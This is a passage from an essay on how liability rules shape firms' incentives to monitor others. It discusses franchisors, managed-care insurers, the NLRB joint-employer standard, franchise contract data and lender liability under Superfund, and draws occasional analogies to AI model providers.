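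The two businesses gain from monitoring if the franchisee has more than $500,000 and lose from it if the franchisee has less. At exactly $500,000, their expected joint cost is $20,000 a year either way. Without monitoring, victims collect $500,000 in 4% of years. With monitoring, accidents happen in 2% of years. Victims collect the full $1,000,000 in half of these cases, because the franchisor is liable too, and $500,000 in the other half. That averages $15,000 a year, and the monitoring costs another $5,000.

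Insurance can take the place of assets, but a poor franchisee and its franchisor won't buy it voluntarily. With $100,000 in assets, no insurance and no monitoring, the two businesses pay an expected $4,000 a year. With monitoring and full insurance at a fair price, they pay $25,000. Somebody else would have to require the insurance, which would mainly benefit victims.

The franchisor's commercial reasons for monitoring can also outweigh its legal risk. Suppose monitoring protects the brand and so increases sales. If the franchisor is never liable, it monitors when this benefit is more than $5,000 a year. Under the control-based rule, the benefit has to be more than $15,000. A restaurant chain whose brand depends on clean kitchens may gain far more than $15,000, in which case it will inspect them under either rule. The choice of rule affects only firms whose benefit is between $5,000 and $15,000.

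A model provider whose name doesn't appear in its deployers' apps may be below both figures. In that case, removing its liability wouldn't lead it to monitor, because monitoring would still cost it $5,000 and mostly help other people. So we can't conclude that such a provider fails to monitor because it fears liability.

The control-based rule in the example is also extreme, because it never makes the franchisor liable if it doesn't monitor. Real courts sometimes hold a firm liable for what it should have found out. Suppose the franchisor would be liable in half of accidents if it monitored. It would still choose to monitor if it would be liable in more than 37.5% of accidents without monitoring. At exactly 37.5%, it expects to pay $15,000 either way. Courts can therefore hold firms that monitor liable more often than firms that don't and still leave them a reason to monitor, provided the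 difference isn't too large and monitoring prevents enough accidents.

The problem is also smaller when monitoring is very effective. If monitoring cut the chance of an accident to 0.1%, the franchisor's expected damages under the control-based rule would be only $500, little more than if it were never liable. The rule does the most harm when monitoring prevents many accidents but many still happen, as is probably usual when a firm reviews a sample of another firm's work.

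Customers can also supply some of the missing incentive. Sykes points out that if customers know how risky each business is and whether it can pay for its mistakes, they will pay less to deal with a risky one. The principal and agent then bear the cost of accidents through lower prices, whichever of them is liable. He didn't expect customers to be this well informed very often. Lower prices also don't protect people who bought nothing, such as a pedestrian hit by a delivery car or a child whose father relied on a chatbot.

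### When the parties can't write a complete contract

Even well-informed customers may not be enough if the choices that matter come after they have paid. Arlen and MacLeod's *Torts, Expertise, and Authority* studies this problem in American managed care, where a health insurer reviews a doctor's proposed treatment and can refuse to cover it. Most of these insurers hire doctors as independent contractors, so at the time of the article they generally weren't liable for the doctors' negligence. Federal law also mostly protected them from liability for refusing coverage.

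The model has a patient, a doctor and an insurer. The patient pays a premium, and the insurer hires the doctor. The doctor then decides how much effort to put into keeping up her expertise, which determines how likely she is to know the right treatment. At the same time, the insurer decides how much authority to exercise, meaning how likely it is to overrule her. When the patient falls ill, the doctor recommends a treatment, and the insurer either accepts it or substitutes a cheaper one. If negligent treatment injures the patient, the patient can sue whoever the law makes liable.

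No contract can fix expertise or authority in advance. Insurers promise to cover "medically necessary" treatment, but this phrase is too vague to determine how often they will overrule a doctor. Licensing boards set minimum standards for doctors, but nobody can write a contract for how carefully a doctor reads the journals. In the model, the expected benefit to the patient is

B = a·b₀ + (1 − a)·[e·b\* + (1 − e)·b̂]

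where a is the chance that the insurer overrules the doctor and e is the chance that the doctor knows the right treatment. The benefit is b₀ from the insurer's choice, b\* from an informed doctor's choice and b̂ from an uninformed doctor's choice.

Under the formula, the more often the insurer overrules the doctor, the less reason she has to become informed. Suppose an informed doctor's treatment is worth 100 to the patient, an uninformed doctor's is worth 60, and the insurer's choice is worth 80. If the insurer never overrules the doctor, raising her chance of being informed by ten percentage points is worth 4 to the patient. If the insurer overrules her half the time, it is worth only 2, because her knowledge is used half as often. In this model, the doctor cares about her patients, but less than they care about themselves. If she counts half of their benefit as her own, her gain when she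 is overruled half the time is only 1, and she studies less than the patient would want.

Without liability, the insurer exercises some authority even when the patient would be better off if it exercised none, because it saves on treatment and has already collected the premium. The doctor always invests too little in expertise. Patients in the model foresee this, and competition leaves insurers with no profit, but the result is still inefficient. Both the patient and the insurer would like the insurer to commit to better behaviour before the patient pays, and liability gives the insurer a way to do so that it otherwise lacks.

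Making the doctor and the insurer each liable for their own mistakes can produce the right amounts of expertise and authority, but only if the court sets damages exactly. Even a good doctor sometimes makes an honest mistake, so excessive damages would lead her to spend too much on avoiding mistakes. In the standard model of negligence, excessive damages do no harm because a careful person avoids them entirely. Damages must also reflect what the doctor's mistake costs the insurer, which a court would struggle to estimate.

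If the insurer and the doctor can agree to penalise each other for negligence, the court can simply set damages equal to the patient's loss. If doctors can pay those damages, it again makes no difference who is liable for their mistakes, because an insurer that isn't liable has to compensate doctors for the risk. But if a doctor can't pay in full, making the insurer liable is strictly better, because the insurer then bears the patient's whole loss and designs the doctor's contract accordingly. Arlen and MacLeod call this entity liability, and it works in their model even though the doctor is an independent contractor.

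An insurer that monitors can also respond to mistakes that hurt nobody, which a court cannot do. Suppose one mistake in ten injures a patient, and each injury causes a loss of $1,000,000. A court hears only about the injuries, so it has to charge the doctor the full $1,000,000 for each one, which may bankrupt her. An insurer that detects every mistake could give her the same incentive by charging $100,000 each time, which she is more likely to be able to pay. But the insurer has little reason to do this unless it is liable, since a doctor who expects to pay more for her mistakes will want higher wages. The provider of the health chatbot would have had a similar advantage over a court, because the bad doses had been appearing for a month before a child was hurt.

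The comparison with franchising is limited, because an insurer without liability tends to exercise too much authority, overruling doctors to save money, while a franchisor that is liable only if it takes control will tend to exercise too little. The same remedy may still suit both. Arlen and MacLeod (2003), in *Malpractice Liability for Physicians and Managed Care Organizations*, conclude that insurers should be liable for their doctors' negligence even if they lack the direct control that traditional vicarious liability requires. An insurer can't escape this liability by giving up control. The argument depends on courts recognising negligence reliably and insurers being able to pay, so it is weaker where either is doubtful.

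### How a legal line changes the amount of control

Reasons unrelated to accidents also affect how much control a firm keeps. Hagiu and Wright (2017), in *Controlling versus enabling*, model a firm and a worker who bring in revenue together. Each has to make some effort that the other can't make. In franchising, the franchisor advertises the brand and the outlet's manager chooses how hard to work. Other decisions, such as how much to spend on staff, could be made by either side. In the simplest version, with one worker and similar costs on both sides, all the decisions that either side could make should go to whichever keeps the larger share of the revenue, because it gains more from making them well.

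A legal test based on control interferes with this choice. If keeping certain decisions makes a firm an employer and adds costs, the firm may hand those decisions to workers even though it would have made them better. Hagiu and Wright consider a law that classifies workers wrongly. In their example, regulators make a firm provide employment benefits to workers who control every decision that either side could make. They don't model accident liability.

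In the basic model, this mistake changes nothing, for much the same reason Sykes gives about liability. The firm and the worker can adjust the fixed payment between them until each is as well off as before. The mistake does matter if the worker is short of cash. The firm can't charge him a larger fixed fee, so it recovers its costs by taking a larger share of the revenue. He then has less reason to work hard because he keeps less of each extra dollar he earns, and both profits and overall welfare fall. Independent workers become less profitable for the firm, so it would presumably take back control in some cases where it would otherwise have left control with the worker.

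Hagiu and Wright (2019), in *The status of workers and platforms in the sharing economy*, find that classifying workers as independent too readily or too reluctantly, given the control they really have, can hurt firms, overall welfare and sometimes the workers themselves. Hagiu and Wright also explore an intermediate status for firms that keep some decisions and leave others to their workers. Most franchisors would fit that description. A graded status might weaken a firm's incentive to give up control, because taking over one more decision would bring somewhat more responsibility instead of all of it at once.

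### Avoiding knowledge without giving up control

A firm can keep full control over an agent and still prefer not to know what the agent is doing. Chu and Qian (1995), in *Vicarious Liability Under a Negligence Rule*, consider a principal that pays only if its agent was negligent. The principal's monitoring records are often the best evidence of that negligence. An employer with data showing that its driver was speeding may conceal the data, because handing it over may make the employer liable. Courts then spend more to find out what happened.

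Chu and Qian suggest that a court could encourage honesty by lowering the standard of care or reducing the principal's liability. Either change would give the principal less to gain from hiding the evidence, but it would also weaken the reason to be careful. The law could instead make the principal liable for the harm whether or not the agent was negligent, so that evidence of negligence matters less. Kraakman notes that this may reduce the problem but won't remove it as long as monitoring makes the principal more likely to be held liable.

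A firm with good lawyers might prefer never to collect the evidence, because hiding records from a court is risky. This is worse for safety than concealment, because a principal that hides its records can still use them to correct the agent.

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, identifies a related problem with crimes by a company's employees. As Kraakman summarises her argument, monitoring lowers the company's expected penalty by deterring or preventing some crimes, but raises it by making the company more likely to have to pay for the remaining crimes because they are more likely to be discovered. If the second effect is larger, the company may monitor too little or not at all.

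A firm can have reason to watch less even under a rule that makes it liable for every wrong. That rule performed well in the four-rule example, but the example assumed that every accident leads to a successful claim. If the firm's records help more of the remaining victims win, its damages can rise even though fewer people are hurt, as they did for the provider in the example of the ten injured children.

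Arlen wrote about crime, but Kraakman argues that the same effect clearly applies to civil wrongs that are hard to detect. It should matter more for bad advice or misuse of personal data, which many victims never discover, than for a car crash, where everyone knows that something went wrong and who was driving. Some of the harms that deployers cause with AI models are also hard for victims to discover.

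A firm in this position will also favour precautions that don't reveal how the businesses it deals with behave. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, distinguish preventive measures, which make wrongdoing harder or less rewarding, from policing measures, which make it more likely that wrongdoers get caught. A franchisor can require a time-delay safe without learning anything about its franchisees' behaviour, but sending inspectors would give it information that may be used as evidence in court.

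A firm that intends to police its agents may have trouble convincing them that it will. Arlen and Kraakman point out that the threat of an investigation deters agents only if they believe it. After a wrong has occurred, investigating it costs the firm money and can expose it to liability, so agents have good reason to suspect that the firm won't investigate. Partly for this reason, Arlen and Kraakman favour reducing the penalty for firms that do.

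## Did franchisors pull back when their liability risk grew?

If basing liability on control discourages monitoring, franchisors should have pulled back when US regulators widened the kinds of control that could make them liable. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces federal law on unions and collective bargaining, did this in 2015 by broadening its test for joint employers, then narrowed the test in 2020. A joint employer may have to bargain with a union that represents another firm's workers, and it can share liability for retaliation against workers who organise. The test doesn't decide whether a franchisor must pay an injured customer, so this episode shows at most how franchisors respond to one kind of liability.

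### How the joint-employer rule changed

Browning-Ferris Industries runs a recycling plant in Milpitas, California. A staffing company called Leadpoint supplied about 240 workers to sort the waste and clean the plant, and in 2013 a union asked to represent them. NLRB's *Browning-Ferris Industries of California, Inc* (2026) recounts the long dispute that followed. A regional official first decided that Browning-Ferris wasn't a joint employer because it didn't exercise "direct and immediate control" over the workers' conditions, the standard at the time. In August 2015, the Board reversed that decision and changed the standard. Under the new standard, it also considered indirect control, such as instructions relayed through another firm's supervisors, and control that a firm reserved in a contract but never used.

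Franchisors had reason to worry about reserved control. Oxford Economics' *Potential Consequences of the NLRB Joint Employer Rule* (2023), a report for the industry's trade association, explains that they routinely reserve the right to set standards for training, customer service and operations. The standard then changed several more times:

| Date | What happened | Control that can make a firm a joint employer |
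|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | The Board decided *Browning-Ferris* | Direct, indirect or reserved |
| February 2020 | The Board issued a rule | Direct control that the firm actually exercises |
| October 2023 | The Board issued a new rule | Indirect or reserved control would have been enough, but a court vacated the rule in March 2024 before it took effect |
| February 2026 | The Board put the 2020 text back in the federal regulations | Direct control that the firm actually exercises |

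On 23 February 2026, the Board held that Browning-Ferris was a joint employer under a clarified version of the 2015 standard. Four days later, it published the restored 2020 text. The Board used the older standard in *Browning-Ferris* because a federal appeals court had twice sent the case back with instructions about it. The Board said it was applying that standard "as law of the case only" and that it doesn't govern cases that arose after the 2020 rule took effect. So franchisors now face the narrower 2020 test.

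Franchisors were already subject to the first Trump administration's joint employer rule before the Board restored its text, because the 2023 rule never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Formalizes Return of First Trump Joint Employer Rule* (2026) says the restoration changed nothing in practice. But the law may change again. Eskenazi, Stern and Goyal explain in *NLRB Formalizes Joint Employer Rule* that a union has asked the same appeals court to reject the requirement that a firm actually exercise control, and that Congress has been considering bills, such as the American Franchise Act, that could take the question away from the Board.

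The Department of Labor has a separate test for joint employers under the laws on minimum wages, overtime and family leave. According to Proskauer's *There and Back Again* (2026), it has had no rule since 2021, when it rescinded its 2020 rule. It proposed a new one in April 2026, which HR Law Watch's *DOL's Joint Employer Proposal* (2026) still described as a proposal in July. The U.S. Department of Labor's *NPRM Joint Employer Status Under FLSA, FMLA, MSPA* (2026) lists four main factors: whether a firm hires or fires the worker, substantially controls the worker's schedule or conditions, sets the worker's pay, and keeps the worker's employment records. A right that the firm never uses would count for less than one it exercises.

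The proposal would protect some kinds of oversight. Quality standards, sample employee handbooks, and certain contract terms on background checks, workplace safety and harassment policies wouldn't count towards joint employment. But the factor about employment records could discourage monitoring. Payroll records are often the best evidence that a franchisee is underpaying its staff, and a franchisor that maintained them would strengthen the case that it was a joint employer. The exclusions also apply only to the laws the proposal covers, so they wouldn't have helped Domino's in *Patterson*, which was about harassment.

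### What the change should have discouraged

The choice of standard matters to a firm that notices misconduct. In June 2013, a Browning-Ferris manager saw two Leadpoint workers passing a bottle of alcohol at the plant and emailed Leadpoint to request their immediate dismissal. He had also watched security video of a third worker damaging property, and wrote that he hoped Leadpoint would agree to dismiss that worker too. Leadpoint investigated and dismissed two of the three.

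Buchalter's *Browning-Ferris Industries of California* (2026) explains that the Board counted communications like these as indirect control. The 2020 text, which appears in NLRB's *Withdrawal of 2023 Standard for Determining Joint Employer Status* (2026), treats them more leniently. Under that text, a firm doesn't directly control dismissals by reporting misconduct to the workers' employer or by refusing to let a worker continue on the contract. Indirect control matters only if it reinforces evidence of direct control. So the 2015 standard gave a firm more reason to keep quiet about what its cameras had recorded. (Browning-Ferris might well have lost without the emails, because it also set the speed of the conveyor belts and its supervisors told workers how to sort.)

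Under the 2020 rule, a franchisor can keep a contractual right to discipline a franchisee's staff as long as it doesn't use that right. Under the 2015 standard, even an unused right could count against the franchisor, so a cautious franchisor would have removed it from the contract.

But neither standard gave franchisors much reason to stop testing food or collecting sales figures, because both concerned control over employment, such as pay, hours, hiring, discipline and supervision. This limit was less clear at first, and in 2018 the appeals court told the Board to explain how far indirect control extended. A nervous franchisor might therefore have pulled back further than it needed to. Still, the theory mainly predicts that after 2015 franchisors would withdraw from their franchisees' staff matters but continue to monitor the brand.

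### What the industry reported

The International Franchise Association (IFA), the main trade association for franchising, argued that franchisors did pull back. *Expanded Joint Employer Standard Cost $33.3 Billion Annually* (2019) describes more than 75 interviews, about an hour each, that the IFA and Ronald Bird, an economist at the US Chamber of Commerce, conducted with brand executives and franchise owners. The IFA reported that 92% of the people it surveyed said the broader joint employer standard had led to less support from brands. The reported cuts were to guidance about employment law, training, and help with marketing and costs. The IFA estimated the damage to the economy at $33.3 billion a year and 376,000 lost job opportunities.

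The press release's headline says that 92% of respondents thought the standard had harmed their brand, but its text makes a different claim. Oxford Economics reports that 71 of the 77 people interviewed, or 92%, said that franchisors were distancing themselves. It also reports that Bird estimated the cost to franchisees at 2.6% to 4.9% of output. The IFA put the industry's output at $674.3 billion, so the range is about $17.5 billion to $33 billion a year. The headline cost figure therefore appears to come from the top of the range.

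The study's design is a bigger problem. The IFA submitted the study to the Board while asking for a narrower standard, and the interviewees stood to benefit from one. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't rule out that some franchisors cut training to save money and their franchisees blamed the rule. The interviews can show that some franchisors became more distant, as expected, but 77 interviews are weak evidence for a national cost estimate covering more than 730,000 outlets.

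The interviewees' descriptions partly fit the theory. Advice about overtime or hiring could help a union argue that the franchisor was controlling employment, so a cautious lawyer might well tell a franchisor to stop giving it. Pulling back on marketing help is harder to explain this way, since marketing has little to do with how a franchisee treats its workers.

There is better evidence that the legal risk grew. Oxford Economics counted cases in the Board's database with "joint employer" in their names. In the ten years to July 2014, an average of 1.4 a month involved franchise companies. The average rose to 7.0 a month between then and September 2018, before falling to 1.6. Total filings with the Board fell every year from 2013 to 2021, so the rise wasn't part of a general increase.

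But the Board's change of standard can't explain all of this. The count's middle period begins more than a year before the *Browning-Ferris* decision, when the Board's general counsel, its chief prosecutor, authorised 43 complaints that treated McDonald's as a joint employer. A union-backed campaign called Fight for Fifteen was also bringing complaints against fast-food companies. The middle period ends in September 2018, when the Board had proposed a narrower rule but not yet adopted it. Franchisors were also responding to a hostile prosecutor and an organised campaign.

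Oxford Economics also designed questions, commissioned by the IFA, about the Board's next attempt at a broader standard. The IFA put them to franchisees in its 2023 member survey, before the Board had finished the rule. About as many franchisees thought franchisors would increase control over their operations (22%) as thought they would reduce operations and compliance support (21%). Another 20% expected no change, and 38% didn't know. Among franchisees with at least five outlets, 31% expected more control.

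A franchisor facing more liability could reasonably step back to avoid it or, if it expects to be liable anyway, step in to prevent violations. Oxford Economics says both responses are possible and presents both as harmful. Franchisees seemed more worried about increased control than reduced support, with 74% highly concerned about the former and 55% about the latter.

This survey can't show which response is more common. Its respondents were franchisees predicting what franchisors would do, and they chose to take part in a trade association's survey. There was no comparison group, and nobody can check the predictions because the 2023 rule never took effect. The answers do suggest that franchisees didn't see a retreat as the obvious result of broader liability, even after years of IFA warnings about one.

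### What happened to franchise contracts

Franchise contracts let researchers check these claims without relying on people's memories or expectations. A federal rule requires franchisors to give prospective franchisees a disclosure document before they sign, with the standard contract attached. For *The Balance of Power in Franchising*, Atz, Eliason and colleagues (2026) collected 45,892 of these documents from 2009 to 2024, covering about 4,500 chains. They used text-analysis rules to check for more than 20 provisions on matters such as prices, suppliers, territories and access to data.

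The contracts became more favourable to franchisors. The share of chains that promised franchisees an exclusive territory fell from a majority to around 20%. The share with the right to stop franchisees from selling particular products rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the share with the right to change the required product mix rose from 50% to over 60%. Terms that let franchisors influence retail prices also became more common.

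The closest measure of monitoring is a provision that gives the franchisor access to the franchisee's data. The proportion of chains that required franchisees to share point-of-sale data rose from 70% at the start of the period to about 90% by the end. Franchisors often enforce this by making franchisees use a particular point-of-sale system, which records transactions at the till. Atz and colleagues say this lets a franchisor watch a franchisee's operations in real time.

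Changes in the mix of chains don't seem to explain these trends. The sample grew from 186 chains in 2009 to 2,572 in 2024, so newer chains with stricter contracts could have produced a rise on their own. But Atz and colleagues found the same or stronger trends among the 170 chains they could follow for the whole period and the 686 they could follow from 2013. The trends also appeared in all ten of the most common industries in the data.

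Their survey of franchisees points the same way. They received 350 responses and could match 309 of them to particular chains. Of the 161 people who answered a question about how control had changed, 61% said it had become more onerous, 8% said less onerous and 31% said it was the same. At most about one in eighty of the people they contacted responded, and unhappy franchisees may have been more likely to reply. Even so, if franchisors had generally been reducing their control, we might expect more than 8% of respondents to say it had become less onerous.

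But the contracts don't show how franchisors behaved. Three-quarters of survey respondents said they had an exclusive territory, yet almost all belonged to chains whose documents reserved the franchisor's right to compete there. Atz and colleagues suggest that some franchisees don't know the terms of their contracts, or that some franchisors don't use all their power. A franchisor could similarly collect sales data from every outlet and rarely look at it.

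More importantly for the joint-employer question, none of the provisions coded in the study deals with how franchisees hire, pay or supervise their staff, which is where the 2015 standard should have had the most effect. A franchisor could have demanded more pizza sales data while dropping its advice about overtime, and the study would have recorded only the first change.

The study also doesn't test liability rules or estimate what caused the trend, so control might have risen even faster if the Board had not changed its standard. When a chain had no document for a year, Atz and colleagues usually assumed its previous terms still applied. They did this for about 30% of the yearly observations, which makes a brief reduction in control between 2015 and 2020 harder to detect.

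Atz and colleagues offer some other explanations for the rise in control. One is that franchisors tightened their contracts to attract private equity investors. Chains that adopted the stricter terms became 2 to 5 percentage points more likely to be owned by private equity firms within five years, although some chains may have adopted the terms because new owners wanted them. Another explanation is a 2007 Supreme Court decision that made it legally safer to set minimum retail prices. Atz and colleagues don't test whether the decision encouraged franchisors to set prices, but if it did, it would be an example of control increasing because legal risk fell.

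### Requirements that became recommendations

The industry's account and the contract data could both be right if franchisors tightened control over products and prices while turning their rules about employees into advice. *Franchisor Power as Employment Control* (Elmore and Griffith, 2021) provides evidence on this from 44 fast-food franchise contracts from 2016 and records from joint-employer litigation against McDonald's and Domino's.

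The contracts gave franchisors broad rights to monitor. All but one let the franchisor inspect the franchisee's operations, and 22 explicitly allowed inspections without notice. All 44 let the franchisor audit the franchisee's records, a term that can include payroll. Only two chains excluded matters concerning the franchisee's employees. One was Wingstop, whose contract let the company demand business records except those it had no authority over, such as employee records.

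A lawyer might recommend an exception like Wingstop's in response to the 2015 standard. But if many fast-food companies had decided to give up their rights to monitor employment, we would expect more than two of the 44 contracts to have such an exception. The evidence is limited because the contracts are from 2016, only a year after the decision, and Elmore and Griffith didn't compare them with earlier or later ones.

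McDonald's was more careful about what it formally required. It gave franchisees tools for deciding how many workers they needed at different times of day and where to place them, and its representatives gave staffing advice during visits. The company avoided making this advice compulsory, but its evaluations covered staffing and scheduling, and problems could cost a franchisee points. Since McDonald's decided whether franchisees could renew their contracts or buy another restaurant, they had good reason to follow the advice.

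Domino's also presented its scheduling software as a recommendation. One franchisee testified that the company expected him to schedule only as many workers as he needed to meet demand, and that it had sent him a default notice, which can lead to termination of the franchise, for scheduling too few. Another franchisee removed a tip jar after an inspector told him to, because he feared that a default at one store could put all his stores at risk.

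These records show that a franchisor can influence employment without formally requiring anything, but they don't show that franchisors turned requirements into recommendations because of the 2015 decision. Courts had often declined to treat a franchisor's suggestions as control, as the majority did in *Patterson* in 2014, so franchisors already had a reason to call their rules recommendations. Relabelling rules would have helped less under the broader 2015 standard, because the Board could count the influence behind a recommendation as indirect control.

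Elmore and Griffith argue that courts should give more weight to this kind of influence. Their best example is *Salazar v. McDonald's Corp.* (2019), in which workers complained about unpaid overtime. McDonald's had required its franchisee to use a payroll system that failed to record some of the overtime the workers were owed. A federal appeals court held that McDonald's wasn't a joint employer and described its role as giving the franchisee "bad tools or bad advice". Elmore and Griffith conclude that franchisors have little incentive to prevent such violations or even to make sure their own systems don't cause them.

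That is a reasonable criticism of the narrow test, but counting more kinds of influence could discourage useful monitoring. One Domino's franchisee said the company had threatened him with default for reasons that included failing to pay employees properly and failing to keep proper pay records. Elmore and Griffith cite this as evidence of Domino's control over employment, but we would also want a franchisor to act this way if it found that a franchisee was underpaying people. In *Cano v. DPNY, Inc.*, a court let workers add Domino's as a defendant partly because they alleged that it had access to pay records showing the violations. A franchisor's lawyer could conclude from these cases that it is safer not to look at payroll.

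Some caution is necessary with this evidence too. Elmore and Griffith favour broader liability, and much of their material comes from cases in which the government tried to prove that a franchisor had control. The Board settled its case against McDonald's in 2019 on terms that favoured the company. A trial court dismissed the New York attorney general's suit against Domino's, and the attorney general had appealed by the time Elmore and Griffith wrote.

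### How much did franchisors withdraw?

Franchisors probably did not cut back widely on monitoring. Their rights to data were much more common in 2024 than in 2009, almost all fast-food companies still had inspection rights a year after *Browning-Ferris*, and few franchisees reported that control had loosened. Fear of liability under the Board's standard would have had to be very strong to outweigh franchisors' commercial reasons for monitoring, and joint-employer claims against them usually failed in court anyway.

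It is more plausible that franchisors withdrew only from employment matters. Franchise owners and executives told the IFA that this happened, and the legal test would encourage it. Franchise lawyers still give similar advice. In its commentary on the February 2026 decision, Buchalter warns franchisors that directing daily work, limiting wages or dictating staffing levels may attract scrutiny. But the IFA's interviews are the only direct evidence here that franchisors withdrew, and they can't show how many did so or how much difference it made.

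Some franchisors may have changed only their wording. A McDonald's representative who recommends a staffing level and then deducts points from franchisees that ignore it has pulled back only a little. Neither the contracts nor the industry surveys show whether anyone still checks that franchisees' workers get paid, which is what matters to those workers.

Even a narrow withdrawal could do harm. Atz and colleagues cite Lakhani and Ouyang, who found that franchised restaurants invest less in human resources than company-owned ones. A small franchisee may have nobody on staff who understands overtime law, so losing the franchisor's guidance could matter more than its modest cost suggests.

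Researchers could run a better test using disclosure documents. They could code what each chain says about hiring, training and payroll, and compare fast-food chains, where organisers were most active, with chains in industries where unions rarely appear. If liability made franchisors pull back selectively, the fast-food chains should have dropped more of these terms than the other chains after 2015 and restored some of them after 2020. Their terms on food quality and sales data should have changed much less. Researchers would still need inspection reports or payroll audits to find out whether the chains' behaviour changed along with their contracts.

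## What happened when lenders and online hosts faced the same choice?

The joint-employer rule kept changing, and nobody directly measured how franchisors behaved. Bank lending offers a cleaner test because researchers could compare three US states with the rest of the country. A federal appeals court appeared to widen lenders' liability for pollution in those states in 1990, and Congress narrowed it again in 1996. The law on online hosts includes liability that depends on what a firm knows, which the franchise cases mostly lack.

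### When a lender pays for its borrower's pollution

The US Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of a contaminated site pay to clean it up, along with the firms that produced or transported the waste. They can be liable even if they were not careless, and one of them may have to pay the whole bill. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) cites an average cleanup cost of $25 million to $30 million in 1995.

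A lender that holds a mortgage on a factory can look like an owner on paper. Congress therefore exempted anyone who holds such an interest mainly to secure a loan and does so "without participating in the management" of the site. A lender could lose this exemption by getting too involved in its borrower's business, much as a franchisor can become liable by running its franchisee's business.

The early cases gave lenders considerable freedom. *The Law of Environmental Lender Liability* (Burcat, Shorey and colleagues, 1991) describes a 1985 decision, *United States v. Mirabile*, in which the court asked whether a lender had taken part in the site's day-to-day operations. One bank's loan officer had monitored the borrower's accounts and set up a system of reports to the bank, which the court considered harmless. But there was also testimony that he had insisted on changing the manufacturing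 and reassigning staff, so the court refused to dismiss the claim against his bank.

*United States v. Fleet Factors* seemed to change the test. Fleet had lent money to Swainsboro Print Works, a cloth printer in Georgia that went bankrupt. In *Fleet Factors Corp., Petitioner v. The United States of America*, a brief filed with the Supreme Court in December 1990, the Justice Department said the government had spent about $375,000 removing hazards, including some 700 leaking drums of chemicals and 44 truckloads of asbestos. The government wanted Fleet to pay, alleging that it had approved the printer's shipments, set prices for its excess stock, decided when to lay off workers and controlled access to the plant.

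The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, ruled in 1990 that these facts would be enough to make the lender liable if the government proved them. It added that a lender would be liable, even if it didn't run the plant or take part in decisions about waste, if it was involved in management broadly enough to suggest that it "could affect hazardous waste disposal decisions if it so chose".

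Many lenders concluded that the mere capacity to influence a borrower could now make them liable. Fogarty (1991), a lawyer at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writing in a personal capacity, argued in *The Legal Case Against Lender Liability* that they had misread the decision. Fogarty pointed out that a lender first had to be actually involved in management to be liable. The court had also said that lenders could monitor any aspect of a borrower's business. When the case went back for trial, the judge held Fleet liable, but the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1993) attributes this to the actions of Fleet's agents. Fleet had hired contractors to auction and remove the plant's equipment, and the government alleged that these contractors had moved the drums and knocked asbestos loose from the pipes.

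*Fleet Factors* did not make a lender liable just for monitoring a borrower. But Fogarty accepted that lenders would probably restrict credit to environmentally risky businesses until somebody dispelled their fears, whether or not those fears were justified.

### Did lenders look harder or walk away?

Judges disagreed about what liability would do to monitoring. The Eleventh Circuit expected its ruling to encourage lenders to investigate borrowers' waste systems and insist on improvements. A year earlier, in *Guidice v. BFG Electroplating*, a federal court in Pennsylvania had predicted the opposite. It thought that making banks easy to sue would lead them to drop troubled borrowers and call in their loans, and that banks would monitor more if they were hard to sue.

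Some lenders did turn borrowers away for fear of cleanup liability. Burcat and colleagues quote an American Bankers Association estimate that 75% of banks had changed how they lent to businesses such as gasoline stations. American Banker's *Broader Shield Is Sought Against Cleanup Liability* reports preliminary results from another of the association's surveys, in which 63% of responding lenders had rejected loan applications for this reason. Banks wanted a wider exemption at the time, so these figures need the same caution as the franchise industry's.

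Borrowers reported a smaller problem. The Small Business Administration's *The Impact of Environmental Liability on Access to Capital for Small Business* (1996) surveyed 1,322 small firms. More than one in ten of those that had applied for a loan said environmental liability had been a barrier. Riskier firms were generally more likely to be rejected by at least one lender, but across the whole sample they were about as likely as other firms to get the full amount they wanted and complete their projects, although manufacturers did worse. The study may miss part of the harm, because some risky firms had been put off applying.

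Lenders also vetted borrowers more closely before lending. According to Burcat and colleagues, businesses in many industries could hardly get a loan without paying for an environmental audit. Among the small firms that reported a barrier, more than 22% cited the cost of inspections that banks required. But an audit before a loan doesn't show whether the bank kept monitoring the borrower afterwards.

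### What happened after Congress protected lenders

The EPA tried to reassure lenders with a rule in 1992, but a federal appeals court struck it down, ruling that only courts could decide how far Superfund liability reached. Congress settled the matter with amendments in 1996, which Buzbee (1996) found "buried deep" in an appropriations act of several thousand pages.

Under the amended law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, a lender counts as participating in management only if it actually takes part. The capacity to influence a site or an unused right to control it isn't enough. A lender may inspect the site, put environmental conditions in the loan and enforce them, give advice, and require the borrower to clean up a spill. It loses its protection if it takes over responsibility for handling hazardous substances, or runs the site much as a manager would.

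Bellon found that pollution rose after 1996, though it should have fallen if fear of liability had been holding lenders back from supervising borrowers. The 2021 draft compares changes at factories in the Eleventh Circuit after the Act with changes at factories elsewhere, so that nationwide trends cancel out. On-site pollution at the Eleventh Circuit factories increased by 13.7% relative to the others, and they became 17.54% more likely to commit at least one environmental violation.

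Bellon found no significant change in output, so the factories weren't just producing more. Smokestack emissions, which Superfund didn't regulate, didn't change significantly either. The effect was larger among heavily indebted firms and firms close to bankruptcy, where a lender has the most influence and the most reason to worry. Bellon also checked 12 measures of state economies, taxes and government finances and found no separate shift in the three states that could explain the result.

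*Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), the later version of the study, reports that firms whose lenders faced less liability cut investment in pollution-reducing technology by 14.7%. It also finds that lenders facing more liability offered worse loan terms, which gave borrowers a financial reason to pollute less. These lenders may have monitored borrowers by making shorter loans, since borrowers would have to satisfy them again sooner to renew.

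Neither version shows that lenders inspected less often. In 2021, Bellon lacked good data on firms' bank loans, so the lenders' role had to be inferred from what borrowers did. The 1996 Act also gave lenders more protection after they foreclosed on a property, and that change, rather than the new definition of management, may explain some of the effect.

Still, the result fits poorly with the expectation that firms will monitor more once the law stops penalising control. I think this is because lenders couldn't easily give up the kind of control that *Fleet Factors* seemed to penalise. A bank needs loan conditions and access to the site to protect its collateral. If having those powers is enough to make it liable, it gains little by not using them. As long as it keeps lending, it is much like the franchisor in the earlier example that was always liable and therefore chose to monitor. The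 1996 Act made lenders more like the franchisor that was never liable and had no legal reason to monitor.

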